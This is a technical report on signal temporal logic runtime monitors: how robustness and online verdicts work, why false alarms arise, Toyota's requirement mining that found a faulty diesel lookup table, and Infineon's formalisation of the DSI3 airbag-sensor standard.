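# Temporal logic runtime monitors in cars, aircraft and medical devices: what happened when they were used

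## What a temporal logic monitor checks and how far each trial went

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed, a drone's altitude or a patient's blood glucose. An STL formula sets limits on these quantities and specifies when, or for how long, the limits must hold. For example, whenever a car's gap to the vehicle ahead falls below one second, the gap must recover within five seconds. Software can translate the formula into a runtime monitor, a program or circuit that reads the signals and reports whether the requirement holds. A trace is the recorded values from one run, and a monitor's specification is the set of formulas it checks. A violation is a monitor's report that a formula does not hold, even if nothing was wrong with the machine.

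Temporal logic monitoring is a form of runtime verification, which *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes as observing a system's executions to check its expected behaviour. Static verification instead tries to prove that no possible run breaks the rule. A monitor checks only the runs that happen, and often only the beginning of each, so it proves nothing about the rest. Engineers often have little choice but to monitor machines that mix software with physics. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), reports that the complexity of the models limits formal proofs of safety to small instances.

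### Formulas and robustness

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, which makes a comparison on a signal at one instant, such as "speed is at most 30". Connectives (and, or, not, if–then) combine predicates, and temporal operators apply them over a window of time. "Always[0,5] φ" requires φ at every moment from now until five seconds from now. "Eventually[0,2] φ" requires φ at some moment within the next two seconds. "φ until[0,3] ψ" requires ψ at some moment within the next three seconds, and φ at every moment until then.

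The operators can be nested, and most useful rules nest them. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives the example of a circuit whose signal must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, the signal must also drop to between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. This second requirement is written "if the trigger rises, then eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (|x| < 1)". Maler and Ničković had introduced STL in 2004, and electronic circuits were among its early uses.

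A plain monitor answers yes or no. STL also allows a numerical answer, the robustness, which gives the amount by which a trace satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a formula. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on a monitoring library from Toyota's North American research arm and the Austrian Institute of Technology, show two runs of a controller whose output must always stay at or below 1.1. One run peaks just under the limit and has robustness +0.048. The other overshoots and has robustness −0.198. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards:

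- The predicate "speed is at most 30" has robustness 30 minus the speed.
- "Not φ" reverses the sign of φ's robustness.
- "φ and ψ" takes the smaller of the two values, "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" takes the minimum of φ's robustness over the window.
- "Eventually φ" takes the maximum over the window.
- For "φ until ψ", the monitor looks at each moment in the window and takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's lowest robustness on the way there. The largest of these results is the answer.

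A monitor might check that, for every second from 0 to 5, a car's speed is at most 30 at that second or within the next 2 seconds. This rule is written always[0,5] eventually[0,2] (speed ≤ 30). In this example, the car's speeds at seconds 0 to 7 are 28, 32, 33, 29, 31, 34, 33 and 28.

| Second | Speed | Margin (30 − speed) | Largest margin from now to 2 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
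| 1 | 32 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 31 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 34 | −4 | 2 |
| 6 | 33 | −3 | |
| 7 | 28 | 2 | |

The last column shows the robustness of the "eventually" part. At second 1 the car is too fast, but it slows to 29 at second 3, so "eventually" holds at second 1 with a margin of 1. At second 4 the next two readings are worse than the current one, so the best margin is the current −1. "Always" takes the minimum of the column, so the rule fails by 1 unit at second 4.

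The worst second alone determines the robustness of the whole trace. This suits safety rules, but it means that robustness doesn't show how often a rule failed. Bartocci and colleagues explain that a signal gets the same verdict as the recorded one if the two differ by less than the robustness at every point. In the example, every entry in the last column is at least 1 unit from zero, so errors below 1 unit in the speed readings could not change any of the six answers. Robustness also guides falsification, in which an optimiser varies the inputs to a simulated system to lower the robustness and stops when it drops below zero.

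### Why the verdict comes late

The failure counts as occurring at second 4, but no monitor could have reported it then, because the car had until second 6 to slow down. The reading of 33 at second 6 confirmed the failure.

This matters little in offline monitoring, where the monitor checks a finished recording, but an online monitor checks while the system runs and needs a way to handle an unfinished trace. One option is to add a third verdict, "unknown", to true and false, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists as part of classic online monitoring. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) computes an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trace could still have. The outcome is certain once the whole interval is negative (failure) or positive (success). In the speed example, this method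 gives an interval from −4 to 1 at second 5, so the outcome is still undecided. At second 6 the interval is −3 to −1, so the rule has failed whatever the car does next. At second 7 it shrinks to exactly −1.

A monitor can detect early that an "always" rule has failed, but it can confirm that the rule held only at the end of the rule's time window. An "eventually" rule can pass early but can fail only when its window ends, so the monitor can't raise an alarm about a missing response, such as a car that should have slowed and did not, until the allowed time has run out.

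Some tools build the wait into the formula. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite a rule about the future as a rule about the past, a step they call pastification. "If a request arrives, a grant follows within 5 seconds" becomes "if a request arrived exactly 5 seconds ago, a grant has come at some time since". *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) accepts only past-time operators, so it gives an immediate answer at every step. With either approach, the monitor still can't detect a missing response until the 5 seconds have passed. An engineer who wants an earlier warning has to write a rule that triggers earlier. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler suggests flagging a customer who has already waited for most of the permitted time, while there is still a chance to serve them.

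Simulations of industrial car models can take hours, and an online monitor can shorten them by stopping a run as soon as its verdict is certain. Deshmukh and colleagues measured savings of 10 to 20 percent of simulation time in most of their experiments, with less than 1 percent overhead.

### Metric temporal logic and stream-based languages

STL grew out of metric temporal logic (MTL), which has the same timed operators but applies them to statements that are either true or false at each moment. In MTL the speed rule would read "always[0,5] eventually[0,2] slow", and other software or a separate definition would have to determine what counts as slow. STL puts the comparison "speed ≤ 30" inside the formula. Robustness can be defined for both languages. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, by Fainekos and Pappas, defines it for MTL formulas over signals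 whose values have a meaningful distance between them. Authors use the two names loosely. The R2U2 monitors for NASA's unmanned aircraft use relatives of MTL, so their results should not be credited to STL.

Stream-based monitoring departs further from logic and looks more like programming. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes sensor readings as input streams, computes output streams from them using equations, and raises a trigger when a condition on an output stream becomes true. An output stream can refer to its own previous value, so it can keep a running total or average, for which basic STL has no operator. Triggers usually describe what should not happen, whereas STL formulas usually describe what should, so a trigger firing corresponds to an STL formula being violated. RTLola,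 the language of the monitors on German research drones and Volocopter aircraft, is stream-based. Success with RTLola is evidence that engineers can formally specify and monitor an aircraft's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about STL, because the stream equations may compute things that an STL formula could not.

### From recorded logs to products in service

A monitor does not depend on where its trace came from, so the same formula can be used both in early trials and in trials close to a working product. In the least intrusive use, engineers run the monitor on a laptop over logs recorded in an earlier test or flight, which changes nothing on the monitored machine. A doctoral thesis by Schirmer (2026) on monitoring unmanned aircraft includes algorithms for checking recorded logs.

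In simulation, both the machine and its surroundings are mathematical models, and the monitor acts as a test oracle, which decides whether a test passed. On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the real controller runs on its real computer, but a model still simulates the vehicle or aircraft. Timing starts to matter at this stage because the model has to run in real time.

In a test vehicle or test flight, the monitor reads real sensors, which are noisy and sometimes drop out, and it shares the machine's limited computing power. Under these conditions, Bartocci and colleagues write, the monitor must run at least as fast as the system it observes, can usually pass through the data only once, and must not use so much processor time or memory that it disturbs the software it is monitoring. The last stage is a product in customers' hands, and by then someone must also have decided what happens when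 the alarm sounds.

The order of these stages does not exactly match how realistic they are. A log from a real flight captures more real-world conditions than a hardware bench does, even though the monitor reads the log on the ground. The useful questions about any trial are whether the signals were real, whether the monitor ran live, and whether anything acted on its output.

Public evidence is scarcest for the last stage, monitors in products on sale. Bartocci and colleagues state that most of the work they survey comes from monitoring simulations at design time. The automotive uses they describe are searching models for faults, recovering or cataloguing requirements, and checking against a communication standard, and none is a monitor in a car on sale. Maler, one of STL's two inventors, introduced his remarks on monitoring working systems as common sense and speculation outside his own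 expertise. He also pointed out that products have had simpler monitors for as long as there have been dashboards, such as the speed indicator and, later, the circuit that fires an airbag. The public record lacks accounts of temporal logic monitors in products, but manufacturers have little reason to publish them, so this does not show that no such product exists. One reason there may be few, according to Ulus, is that the tools have incompatible languages and conflicting definitions of the same operators, which holds back industrial use.

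### False alarms

A false alarm is a violation that engineers have inspected and attributed to the rule or the data rather than to a fault in the system. Until someone inspects it, a violation is neither a false alarm nor a discovery. The usual causes of false alarms are an overly strict rule, an artefact of sampling or start-up, and sensor error. The speed example can produce all three.

Suppose engineers look at the failure at second 4 and conclude that taking 3 seconds to slow down would have been safe. With a 3-second window, the reading of 28 at second 7 satisfies the rule, so the violation was caused by a time limit that was too short, not by a fault in the car. Maler argues that such errors are to be expected with physical machines. Engineers can write a complete list of properties that separates good behaviour from bad for a chip that implements a protocol, but nobody has such a list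 for an engine or an aircraft. There, engineers have only expectations about typical curves and values, and a formula turns one of those expectations into a hard boundary.

Sampling can make the monitor report a false violation or miss a real one. If the logger had kept only the even seconds, the speeds would be 28, 33, 31 and 33. The monitor would then report a violation at second 2, because the reading of 29 at second 3, which satisfied the rule, is missing. If the logger had kept only the odd seconds, the speeds would be 32, 29, 34 and 28. Every check would pass, and the monitor would miss the real violation at second 4.

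*Model-bounded monitoring* handles such gaps more cautiously, using a model of the system to work out what could have happened between samples. It can therefore raise false alarms about violations that were possible but did not occur. *Model-bounded monitoring of hybrid systems* (2021) tested this by thinning a dense recording to sampling intervals from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The rule required two velocity components to stay between −1 and 1. Runs that came close to breaking it produced false alarms even at short intervals. The experimenters judged 600 milliseconds reasonable for this benchmark if false alarms were acceptable on runs with robustness of 0.15 or less.

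A rule can give a wrong result at start-up if it refers to a value that does not exist yet. Stream languages make the person writing the rule supply a default, often zero. If a car is already moving when monitoring starts, its speed would appear to jump from 0 to 28 at the first second, and a rule that limits the change in speed between readings would raise a false alarm.

Finkbeiner and colleagues follow an ISO standard on measurement and divide sensor error into an offset that stays the same for every reading from a sensor and a random error that differs each time. A speed sensor that reads 1.5 units too high would turn the passes at seconds 1, 2 and 3 into violations, and one that reads 1.5 units too low would hide the failure at second 4.

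The two kinds of error also accumulate differently. Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a warehouse robot that tracks its position by adding up the distances it has moved. When it drives out and back, the fixed offset cancels but the random errors keep growing. Their online monitor raises an alarm only if more than 65 percent of the possible range of positions lies outside the permitted area, and on one example path it stayed silent. Their offline method, which analyzed the whole path together, found that no single offset could explain the readings at two separate points and still keep the robot inside, so the online monitor had missed a real violation. Tolerating sensor error reduces false alarms but risks missing faults, so a low false-alarm count is not enough to judge a monitor without some idea of what it missed.

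A violation count also needs a denominator. The one violation in the speed example can be reported as one per trace, one in six evaluated seconds, or, since the recording lasted 7 seconds, more than 500 an hour. A pilot or driver cares about alarms per hour of operation. A test engineer with a thousand recordings to review cares about alarms per trace, and whoever maintains the specification needs alarms per rule, since one badly chosen threshold can cause nearly all of them.

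Even the per-rule figure can mislead, because an if–then rule passes whenever its "if" part never happens. Yamaguchi and colleagues show a trace in which no request ever arrives, yet the request–grant rule holds with robustness +1. Similarly, a headway rule that passes on a hundred drives has been tested only on the drives where the car came too close to another. Few published accounts of these monitors give a denominator of any kind, and without one a false-alarm count from a test flight cannot be compared with a count from a simulation campaign.

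## Toyota engine controllers: recovering requirements from simulations

An engineer can write an STL formula only after deciding, in numbers, what the system should do. The powertrain group at Toyota's technical center in the United States often had not made that decision. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) quotes the kind of requirements industrial designers work with, such as "better fuel-efficiency", "signal should eventually settle" and "resistance to turbulence", none of which contains a threshold or a time limit. Designers ran simulations, compared the curves with the written phrases, and in some cases relied only on their own experience to judge whether a design was good enough.

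*Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, a position paper by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues from about the same time, describes the wider problem. Requirement documents were careful but written in ordinary language. There was often no record of how high-level goals, such as lower exhaust emissions, translated into goals for a particular component. The problem was worse for old control software, because after years of changes few people besides its original developers could understand it.

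Engineers in the same group modeled the engine in Simulink, a block-diagram simulation tool, and connected it to a model of the controller to form a "closed-loop" model. They could easily simulate such a model but could not prove anything about it, because it could contain lookup tables, variable delays and components with no known equations. The position paper therefore argues for methods that need only the ability to simulate, and it names extracting requirements as the first challenge.

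### How requirement mining works

Requirement mining starts from a template, which is an STL formula with some of its numbers left blank. The language of templates is parametric STL, and a blank can stand for either a threshold or a time. A template for settling might read always[τ, end] (|x| < π), where x is the gap between a pressure and its target. In words, from time τ onwards the pressure stays within π of its target. The engineer has to supply the shape of the rule but not τ or π. A program finds those in a loop:

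1. It takes the simulations it has so far and finds the tightest numbers that make the formula true on all of them.
2. It runs a falsification search for an input that makes the model break the completed formula.
3. If the search succeeds, the program adds the new simulation to its collection and goes back to step 1.
4. If the search uses up its budget without success, the program returns the formula as the mined requirement.

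*Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, a talk on the same work by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, illustrates the loop with invented figures. The initial guess is a settling time of 5 milliseconds and an overshoot (the furthest the signal shoots past its target) of 5 kilopascals. One counterexample raises these to 5.3 and 5.1, and another raises them to 6.3 and 5.6, after which the search finds nothing worse. The engineer can then ask the designer whether 6.3 milliseconds is acceptable, which is much easier to answer than what "should eventually settle" means.

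In step 1, Jin and colleagues use "tightest" to mean that a small change in a number, by an amount the user sets, would make the formula false on some simulation. Without this requirement, a program that looked for the most robust formula would choose the loosest numbers available and report, for example, that the car never exceeds 200 mph.

Many templates are monotone, meaning that if the formula holds for one value of a blank, it also holds for every larger value (or, for some blanks, every smaller one). For example, if a car never exceeds 160 mph in a set of simulations, it never exceeds 170 mph in them either. The program can therefore use binary search, which is faster than trying every combination of values on a grid. For the template "speed is always below π", with π somewhere between 0 and 200 mph, it first tries 100. If that fails, every lower value fails too, so it tries 150 next.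 Eleven tests narrow π down to within 0.1 mph, while a grid with that spacing needs about 2,000. With two blanks, the grid needs about 4 million tests, while binary search on one blank after the other needs about 22.

This shortcut doesn't always apply. For example, if the transmission changes up after 7 seconds, the template "the transmission changes up between s and s + 5 seconds from now" is false for s = 0, true for s = 3 and false again for s = 8, so a failure at one value doesn't show whether to try a higher or lower one. No algorithm can decide in general whether a template is monotone. Jin and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover, which settled each of their four sample formulas in about a tenth of a second. When it can't prove monotonicity, the program uses slower methods.

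A template with two blanks usually has no single tightest answer. For example, a car that accelerates steadily stays below a low speed for a short time and below a high speed for a long time. Both statements are tight, so the engineer has to specify which number matters more.

The main weakness of the method is in step 4, where the optimiser that runs the search can miss a counterexample that exists. A mined requirement is therefore one that the search did not disprove, and its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

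### The transmission and air-fuel models

The first test case was a demonstration model of a four-speed automatic transmission, not a Toyota product. Jin and colleagues first set limits of 4,500 rpm for the engine and 120 mph for the car, and a simulation exceeded both. Because the limits were only illustrative, the violations did not indicate a fault, nor did they show how the model does behave. Mining with the limits left blank returned maximums of about 4,858 rpm and 155 mph after 496 simulations, in less than four minutes.

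Another template was the requirement that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm. When the program gave priority to time, it found that the car needs at least 12.2 seconds. With priority on engine speed, it found that a car held below about 3,280 rpm can still reach 100 mph, but takes about 50 seconds.

The template for gear changes shows how far a mined number can be off. It required the transmission to stay in second gear for at least τ seconds after shifting into it, since rapid shifting makes for a jerky ride. The 2015 journal version, *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues), reports three runs of the same search, each starting the optimiser from a different number of random inputs. The search gave a τ of 1.05 seconds with 5 starting points, 0.137 seconds with 100, and 0.059 seconds with 1,000. Every run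 ended with no counterexample found, but the first answer was at least 17 times too long. The optimiser struggled because gears are whole numbers. The robustness of "gear = 2" stays flat until the gear changes, so the optimiser can't tell from small changes to the input which way to go.

The shortest stays occurred when the transmission passed through second gear on the way from first to third. A search found no shifts from first to second and back, or from third to second and back, which would clearly be undesirable.

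The second model, new in the journal version, was a controller that keeps the ratio of air to fuel in a gasoline engine at 14.7, where the catalytic converter works best. Mining took just under an hour per template. The largest deviation it found was 0.0098, or about 1 percent of the target if it is scaled as in Toyota's published benchmark for this model. The tool also found that the ratio settles to within 0.005 after 1.405 seconds and to within 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds. An engineer could reasonably adopt either result as the requirement, the first to specify how precisely the controller tracks its target or the second to specify how quickly it responds.

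### The faulty lookup table in the diesel model

The third model, the only industrial one, was an experimental controller for the airpath of a diesel engine, with more than 4,000 Simulink blocks. Its inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and its output was the pressure in the intake manifold, through which air enters the cylinders. When Jin and colleagues asked the control designers what mattered, they said it was how far the pressure overshoots when the fuel rate suddenly steps up. Mining the maximum overshoot took eight rounds, 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. The mined values and the time constants are not public because Toyota treated them as proprietary.

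They then mined the settling time. The designer wanted the shortest settling time that kept the remaining error within 10 percent of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the program stopped with a settling time almost as long as the whole simulation and an error still above the tolerance, which made no sense as a requirement. The search had found an input that made the pressure keep oscillating without ever settling, which control engineers call hunting.

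Jin and colleagues discussed the unexpected oscillation with the designers, and it turned out to be a real bug. They traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table, a grid of precomputed numbers that the controller reads instead of calculating its control law. Deshmukh and colleagues report in the talk that the bug was then fixed. It counts here as a real violation, not a false alarm, although the published accounts of how the designers confirmed it are a sentence or two long and mention no test on a physical engine. Jin and colleagues also mention other suspicious behavior in the 2013 paper, but they left open whether it came from the model or from the settings of the simulation software, and nobody publicly classified those violations.

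No one had written a formula for the fault beforehand. To search for oscillation directly, an engineer would have had to guess its amplitude, frequency and start time. The settling template avoided this because each round searched for a signal that settled later than any found before, which led eventually to a signal that didn't settle at all. The method still depended on someone choosing to check settling, and on a designer who could tell that the result was absurd.

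The designers used the finding to correct the model, and also removed some blocks to make the control code faster. The new version, with both changes, had about 3,000 blocks. Mining its requirements took about 4 hours for overshoot (4,733 simulations) and 9 hours for settling (100,828 simulations), and the worst case found no longer showed hunting. This is the most complete example in the Toyota papers of the process from template to violation, repair and recheck.

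### Stopping simulations early

Simulation takes up most of the time in mining, and the online monitor of Deshmukh and colleagues can reduce it by ending runs early. They tested the monitor on a diesel airpath model of more than 3,000 blocks, probably the repaired model or a similar one. The model ran five times slower than a real engine, so simulating about 24 seconds of engine operation took two minutes. They monitored 1,000 runs for each of five settings of two rules. One rule limited overshoot, and the other required the signal to return to a small band within a set time after a large deviation.

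| Rule and setting | Runs stopped early (of 1,000) | Hours without early stopping | Hours with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, setting 1 | 801 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 22% |
| Overshoot, setting 2 | 239 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 8% |
| Overshoot, setting 3 | 0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | none |
| Return to band, setting 1 | 595 | 33.4 | 27.0 | 19% |
| Return to band, setting 2 | 417 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 8% |

Stopping runs early saved less time than the number of stopped runs suggests. In the first row, the monitor stopped four runs in five but saved only a fifth of the time, so the average stopped run had already covered almost three quarters of its length. For the third row, Deshmukh and colleagues chose settings that let no run end early, to measure how much time the monitoring itself added, which was about three minutes in 33 hours. The actual thresholds are again secret, and the paper does not report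 how many stopped runs revealed something a designer would want to fix.

The overhead stays low because the algorithm reuses its earlier calculations. Deshmukh and colleagues compared it with a monitor that recomputes everything at each step, testing both on simulated robots that students had programmed for an online course. For one rule, early stopping cut simulation time from 296 to 240 minutes. The algorithm needed about 4 minutes of computing, while the simpler monitor needed about 200, more than the 56 minutes saved.

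### The 2014 powertrain benchmark

Outside researchers could not test their tools on Toyota's proprietary models, so in 2014 the group published a substitute. *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, by Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, presents three versions of the air-fuel controller. The most detailed is a Simulink model with lookup tables, transport delays and a controller that switches between modes. The other two are progressively simpler, and the last consists only of polynomial equations that some proof tools can handle.

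The controller has four modes. At startup it runs without feedback because the oxygen sensor needs to warm up. In normal mode it uses the sensor to correct the mixture. When the driver presses the pedal far down, it enters power mode, which enriches the mixture to an air-fuel ratio of 12.5. After a sensor failure, it permanently stops using feedback. The benchmark includes STL requirements for all four modes, and the group ran a falsification tool called S-TaLiRo on eight of these requirements, with up to 1,000 simulations for each.

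| Situation | Requirement on the air-fuel ratio | Outcome in all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | Always within 5% of the target | Not falsified |
| Normal mode | Within 2% from 1 second after a throttle jump until the next jump | Not falsified |
| Normal mode | Root-mean-square error over the run below 0.05 | Not falsified |
| Normal mode, sensors and injector at their worst tolerances | At most 10% below the target, and at most 10% above it (two requirements) | Not falsified |
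| Return from power mode to normal | Within 2% from 1 second after the return | Falsified in the first simulation |
| Power mode | Within 20% of 12.5 | Not falsified |
| Startup or failed sensor | Within 10% from 1 second after a throttle jump | Not falsified |

When the controller leaves power mode, its target jumps from 12.5 to 14.7. The mixture is then 15 percent away from the new target, and under the rule, the controller has one second to bring it within 2 percent and keep it there. Jin and colleagues describe this as a hard case for the controller's design. They do not trace the violation to a mistake in the model or say that one second is the right limit, so it is unclear whether the violation is a fault or the rule is too strict.

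The benchmark is weak evidence about Toyota's cars. The group based the requirements on published literature about air-fuel control, and warns that they illustrate how engineers might express good behavior and are not valid for actual industrial models. Neither the real requirements nor the diesel values are public.

### Signal templates and the work they left to engineers

With mining, engineers wrote a template instead of a full requirement, but this was still a burden for those trained in control engineering and not in logic. The gear template, for example, requires the car to stay in second gear for τ seconds after shifting into it. STL has no operator for "the next moment", so the engineer has to write a formula in which the gear is not 2 now, is 2 within some tiny time ε, and is then 2 from ε until τ, with ε set close to the simulation's time step.

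Engineers also had to describe the inputs that the search could try. A description that was too simple could exclude the input that causes trouble, but a more detailed one made the search much slower. When Jin and colleagues described the transmission's inputs with two numbers instead of one, the search needed 513 simulations rather than 120 to find the same maximum speed.

The journal version includes a catalogue of ready-made templates for overshoot, settling time, minimum time in a mode and average error, most of them collected from conversations with designers. Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, then turned this idea into a library, *ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016). Each of its "signal templates" describes a characteristic signal shape and has numbers that the user can tune. A designer can use the templates to sort simulated behaviors by shape, or have a program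 find the worst values of those numbers for a given model, which is requirement mining again. Kapinski and colleagues say, based on two case studies, that the library improves productivity. Bosch's requirement patterns, which a later section covers, also spare engineers from writing formulas from scratch.

Even with a library, designers have to choose the right template. The position paper concedes that templates burden designers and asks whether a program could learn the requirement directly from simulations, without a template. Researchers later tried to learn formulas from data in other fields, including recordings of patients on ventilators.

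### Simulated engines and cars on the road

Every result above comes from the design stage, where a violation harms nobody and the repair may be as simple as correcting one number in a table. Deshmukh and colleagues give monitoring of working systems as a reason to develop online algorithms, since a control unit cannot store a whole recording, but they tested theirs only on simulators. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that requirement mining could in principle also use test benches and physical tests, but their case studies used neither. The diesel bug was in an experimental controller, and nothing published suggests that it reached a customer's engine.

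The closest public link to Toyota's production software is an October 2016 paper, *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, by Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues from Toyota Motor Corporation and Berkeley. They started from an issue in a software module that calibrates a linear sensor. They combined requirement mining with software model checking, in which a program examines all possible executions of a piece of code. One reason they gave for the work was the growing number of US recalls related to control software.

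Toyota's later publications are mostly about automated driving and robots. In slides from 2023, Toyota Research Institute of North America argues that engineers cannot call the outcome of a driving test an error until they have formalized correct behavior. The rule "never crash" needs an exception for crashes that another driver causes and the car could not have avoided. By then, engineers at the Toyota InfoTechnology Center had tried STL on two driver-assistance features, which a later section describes.

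Researchers' use of Toyota's material in 2025 and 2026 is easier to document than any use by Toyota or its suppliers. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) cites both the powertrain benchmark and ST-Lib. The automatic transmission model is still a common test case. *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses it to introduce a different approach to the problem the Toyota engineers started with, in which AI agents turn requirements written in ordinary language into STL by asking the user to clarify them. Participants in the annual competition described in Khandait's *ARCH-COMP 2026* (2026) still try to falsify temporal logic requirements on executable models.

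No public document from these two years shows Toyota or a supplier using requirement mining or STL monitors on an engine controller for production, though Toyota kept even a prototype's settling time secret. Toyota's North American research arm has published the RTAMT monitoring library of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who tried it on a simulated home-assistance robot. They sabotaged the path planner so that the robot ran into a desk. The planner's rule failed before the collision rule, and that order correctly pointed to the planner as the cause. They list driver assistance and physical field tests as future work. Field tests would also require different rules, because the collision rule used the true positions of the robot and the obstacles, which only a simulator can supply.

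## Airbag sensor chips at Infineon: checking a communication standard

Toyota's engineers had to get numbers from simulations because their requirements existed only in words. Designers who connect sensors to a car's electronics often have the numbers from the start, because the sensor and the chip that reads it must follow the same written standard. In *Assertion-Based Monitoring in Practice*, Nguyen and Ničković (2014) translated part of such a standard into STL and checked an airbag chip against it. Thang Nguyen worked at the chip maker Infineon Technologies Austria, and Dejan Ničković, one of STL's two inventors, at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT).

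The chip sits between a car's crash sensors and the microcontroller that decides whether and when to fire each airbag. It converts analog signals from accelerometers, pressure sensors and buckle switches into digital data. If it receives or decodes them wrongly, an airbag could go off without a crash. The chip communicates with the sensors using a protocol called DSI3 (Distributed System Interface), defined in the 45-page *DSI3 Bus Standard* (2011) by DENSO, Freescale and TRW.

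### How engineers checked chips before

The company that builds the airbag system gives Infineon the hardware requirements. Infineon's designers and verification engineers then start work almost in parallel. The verification engineers first simulate the blocks, the modules and the whole chip. Next they emulate the design on programmable hardware, which can run scenarios too long to simulate, such as the exchange of millions of sensor messages. Finally they test the real chip in the laboratory.

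In the simulations, engineers made up the inputs, ran the model and judged the waveforms by eye. Nguyen and Ničković call this method ad hoc, inefficient and prone to human error. They estimate that verification takes 60 to 70 percent of the development effort for complex chips of this kind.

Digital chip designers already had a better method, called assertion-based verification. Jakšić (2018), in *Real-Time Monitoring for Correctness and Robustness*, a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, describes this as the chip industry's name for runtime verification. An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks throughout a run. Engineers write it in a language such as SystemVerilog Assertions, which builds on linear temporal logic, an older logic related to MTL and STL. The major vendors of simulation tools support such languages. An engineer can attach an assertion to a signal deep inside the design,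 so that a violation shows where the fault is, or build it into the silicon to catch bugs after manufacture. Without assertions, engineers program their checkers by hand. Jakšić considers these checkers the weakest part of the usual method, since a wrong condition either passes trivially or raises false alarms.

A sensor interface also depends on how far and how quickly voltages and currents change. Nguyen and Ničković used STL to extend the practice of writing assertions to these analog signals.

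### From the standard to formulas

They formalized DSI3's discovery mode, the start-up phase in which the microcontroller finds out which sensors are present. The power comes on and the voltage rises from zero to a high level. The chip then sends a series of pulses, brief dips in the voltage, to probe for sensors. A connected sensor answers each probe meant for it with a pulse on the current line, and where no sensor is connected the current line stays quiet. The standard sets four timing requirements:

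- At least a minimum time must pass between power-on and the first voltage pulse.
- Discovery must end within a maximum time after power-on.
- Consecutive voltage pulses must come a set time apart.
- A sensor's answer, or its absence, must follow the voltage pulse after a set delay.

These rules became five assertions because the rule about answers needs one formula for a connected sensor and another for an empty place. Both formulas assume that only the first sensor is connected, so a car with a different set of sensors would need different formulas.

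The requirements refer to pulses and answers, but a trace contains only voltages and currents, so each event needed a definition of its own. A voltage pulse begins when the voltage drops out of the high region. The voltage must then pass through a middle band, go below a low threshold, and return through the middle band to the high region. The whole dip must last a set time, give or take a tolerance. In the formula below, "pulse" stands for this definition, P for the required spacing and tol for the tolerance:

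always (pulse → ((not pulse) until[P − tol, P + tol] pulse) or (always not pulse))

- "Always (pulse → …)" applies the rule whenever a pulse begins. Since "pulse" is true only at the instant when the voltage leaves the high region, the formula measures from the start of one pulse to the start of the next.
- "(Not pulse) until[P − tol, P + tol] pulse" requires another pulse to begin inside the permitted window, with none in between.
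- "Or (always not pulse)" excuses the last pulse, which has no successor.

The formula relies on a detail in the definition of "until". Nguyen and Ničković require the left side to hold only strictly between the present moment and the moment when the right side holds. Many definitions also require it to hold at the present moment, when a pulse is just beginning and "not pulse" is therefore false. A tool with that definition, and with an "always" that also includes the present, would report a violation at every pulse of a correct trace. Ulus's complaint about conflicting definitions applies here.

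### Two mismatches and no design fault

Infineon's design consisted of 23 functional modules, some of them simplified. One simulation took two to three hours and produced a trace file of about 210 megabytes. Nguyen and Ničković checked the files offline with AMT (Analog Monitoring Tool), an STL monitor that Ničković had written with Maler. Each of the five assertions took less than 20 seconds to check on an ordinary computer, so all five took under 100 seconds, at most 1.4 percent of the simulation time. Nguyen and Ničković do not say how many simulations they checked or how much time on the bus each trace covers.

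AIT led the formalization and revised it several times with Infineon's engineers. The first formula for a sensor's answer did not match the answers in the trace. Its writers had assumed that one of the pulse's slopes must take some time, as it would in any physical circuit, although the standard sets no minimum. At this stage of development, Infineon was using a simplified model in which the current could jump instantly from one level to another.

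In the other mismatch, the trace violated the spacing rule. The formula used a P of 125 microseconds, taken from a table in the standard, but the pulses in the trace were about 250 microseconds apart. Infineon's engineers explained that 125 microseconds was only an average, and that a designer may choose another spacing as long as the hard timing limits hold. With the engineers' value in the formula, the traces passed.

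The spacing violation was therefore a false alarm, and Nguyen and Ničković report no fault in the chip. Their correction replaced 125 microseconds, which came from the standard or a misreading of it, with a value from Infineon's engineers. The assertion now checks that the chip does what its designers intended. This can still catch later mistakes, but it is no longer an independent check of conformance. The minimum wait and the maximum duration remain hard limits from the standard.

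### How much a written standard helps

The job was easier than it was for an engine because the standard supplied the numbers, so nobody had to mine them from simulations. The standard also describes the shape of each pulse as well as its timing. Maler's contrast between protocols and engines applies here too, and a driving function is harder still because it involves traffic and other drivers.

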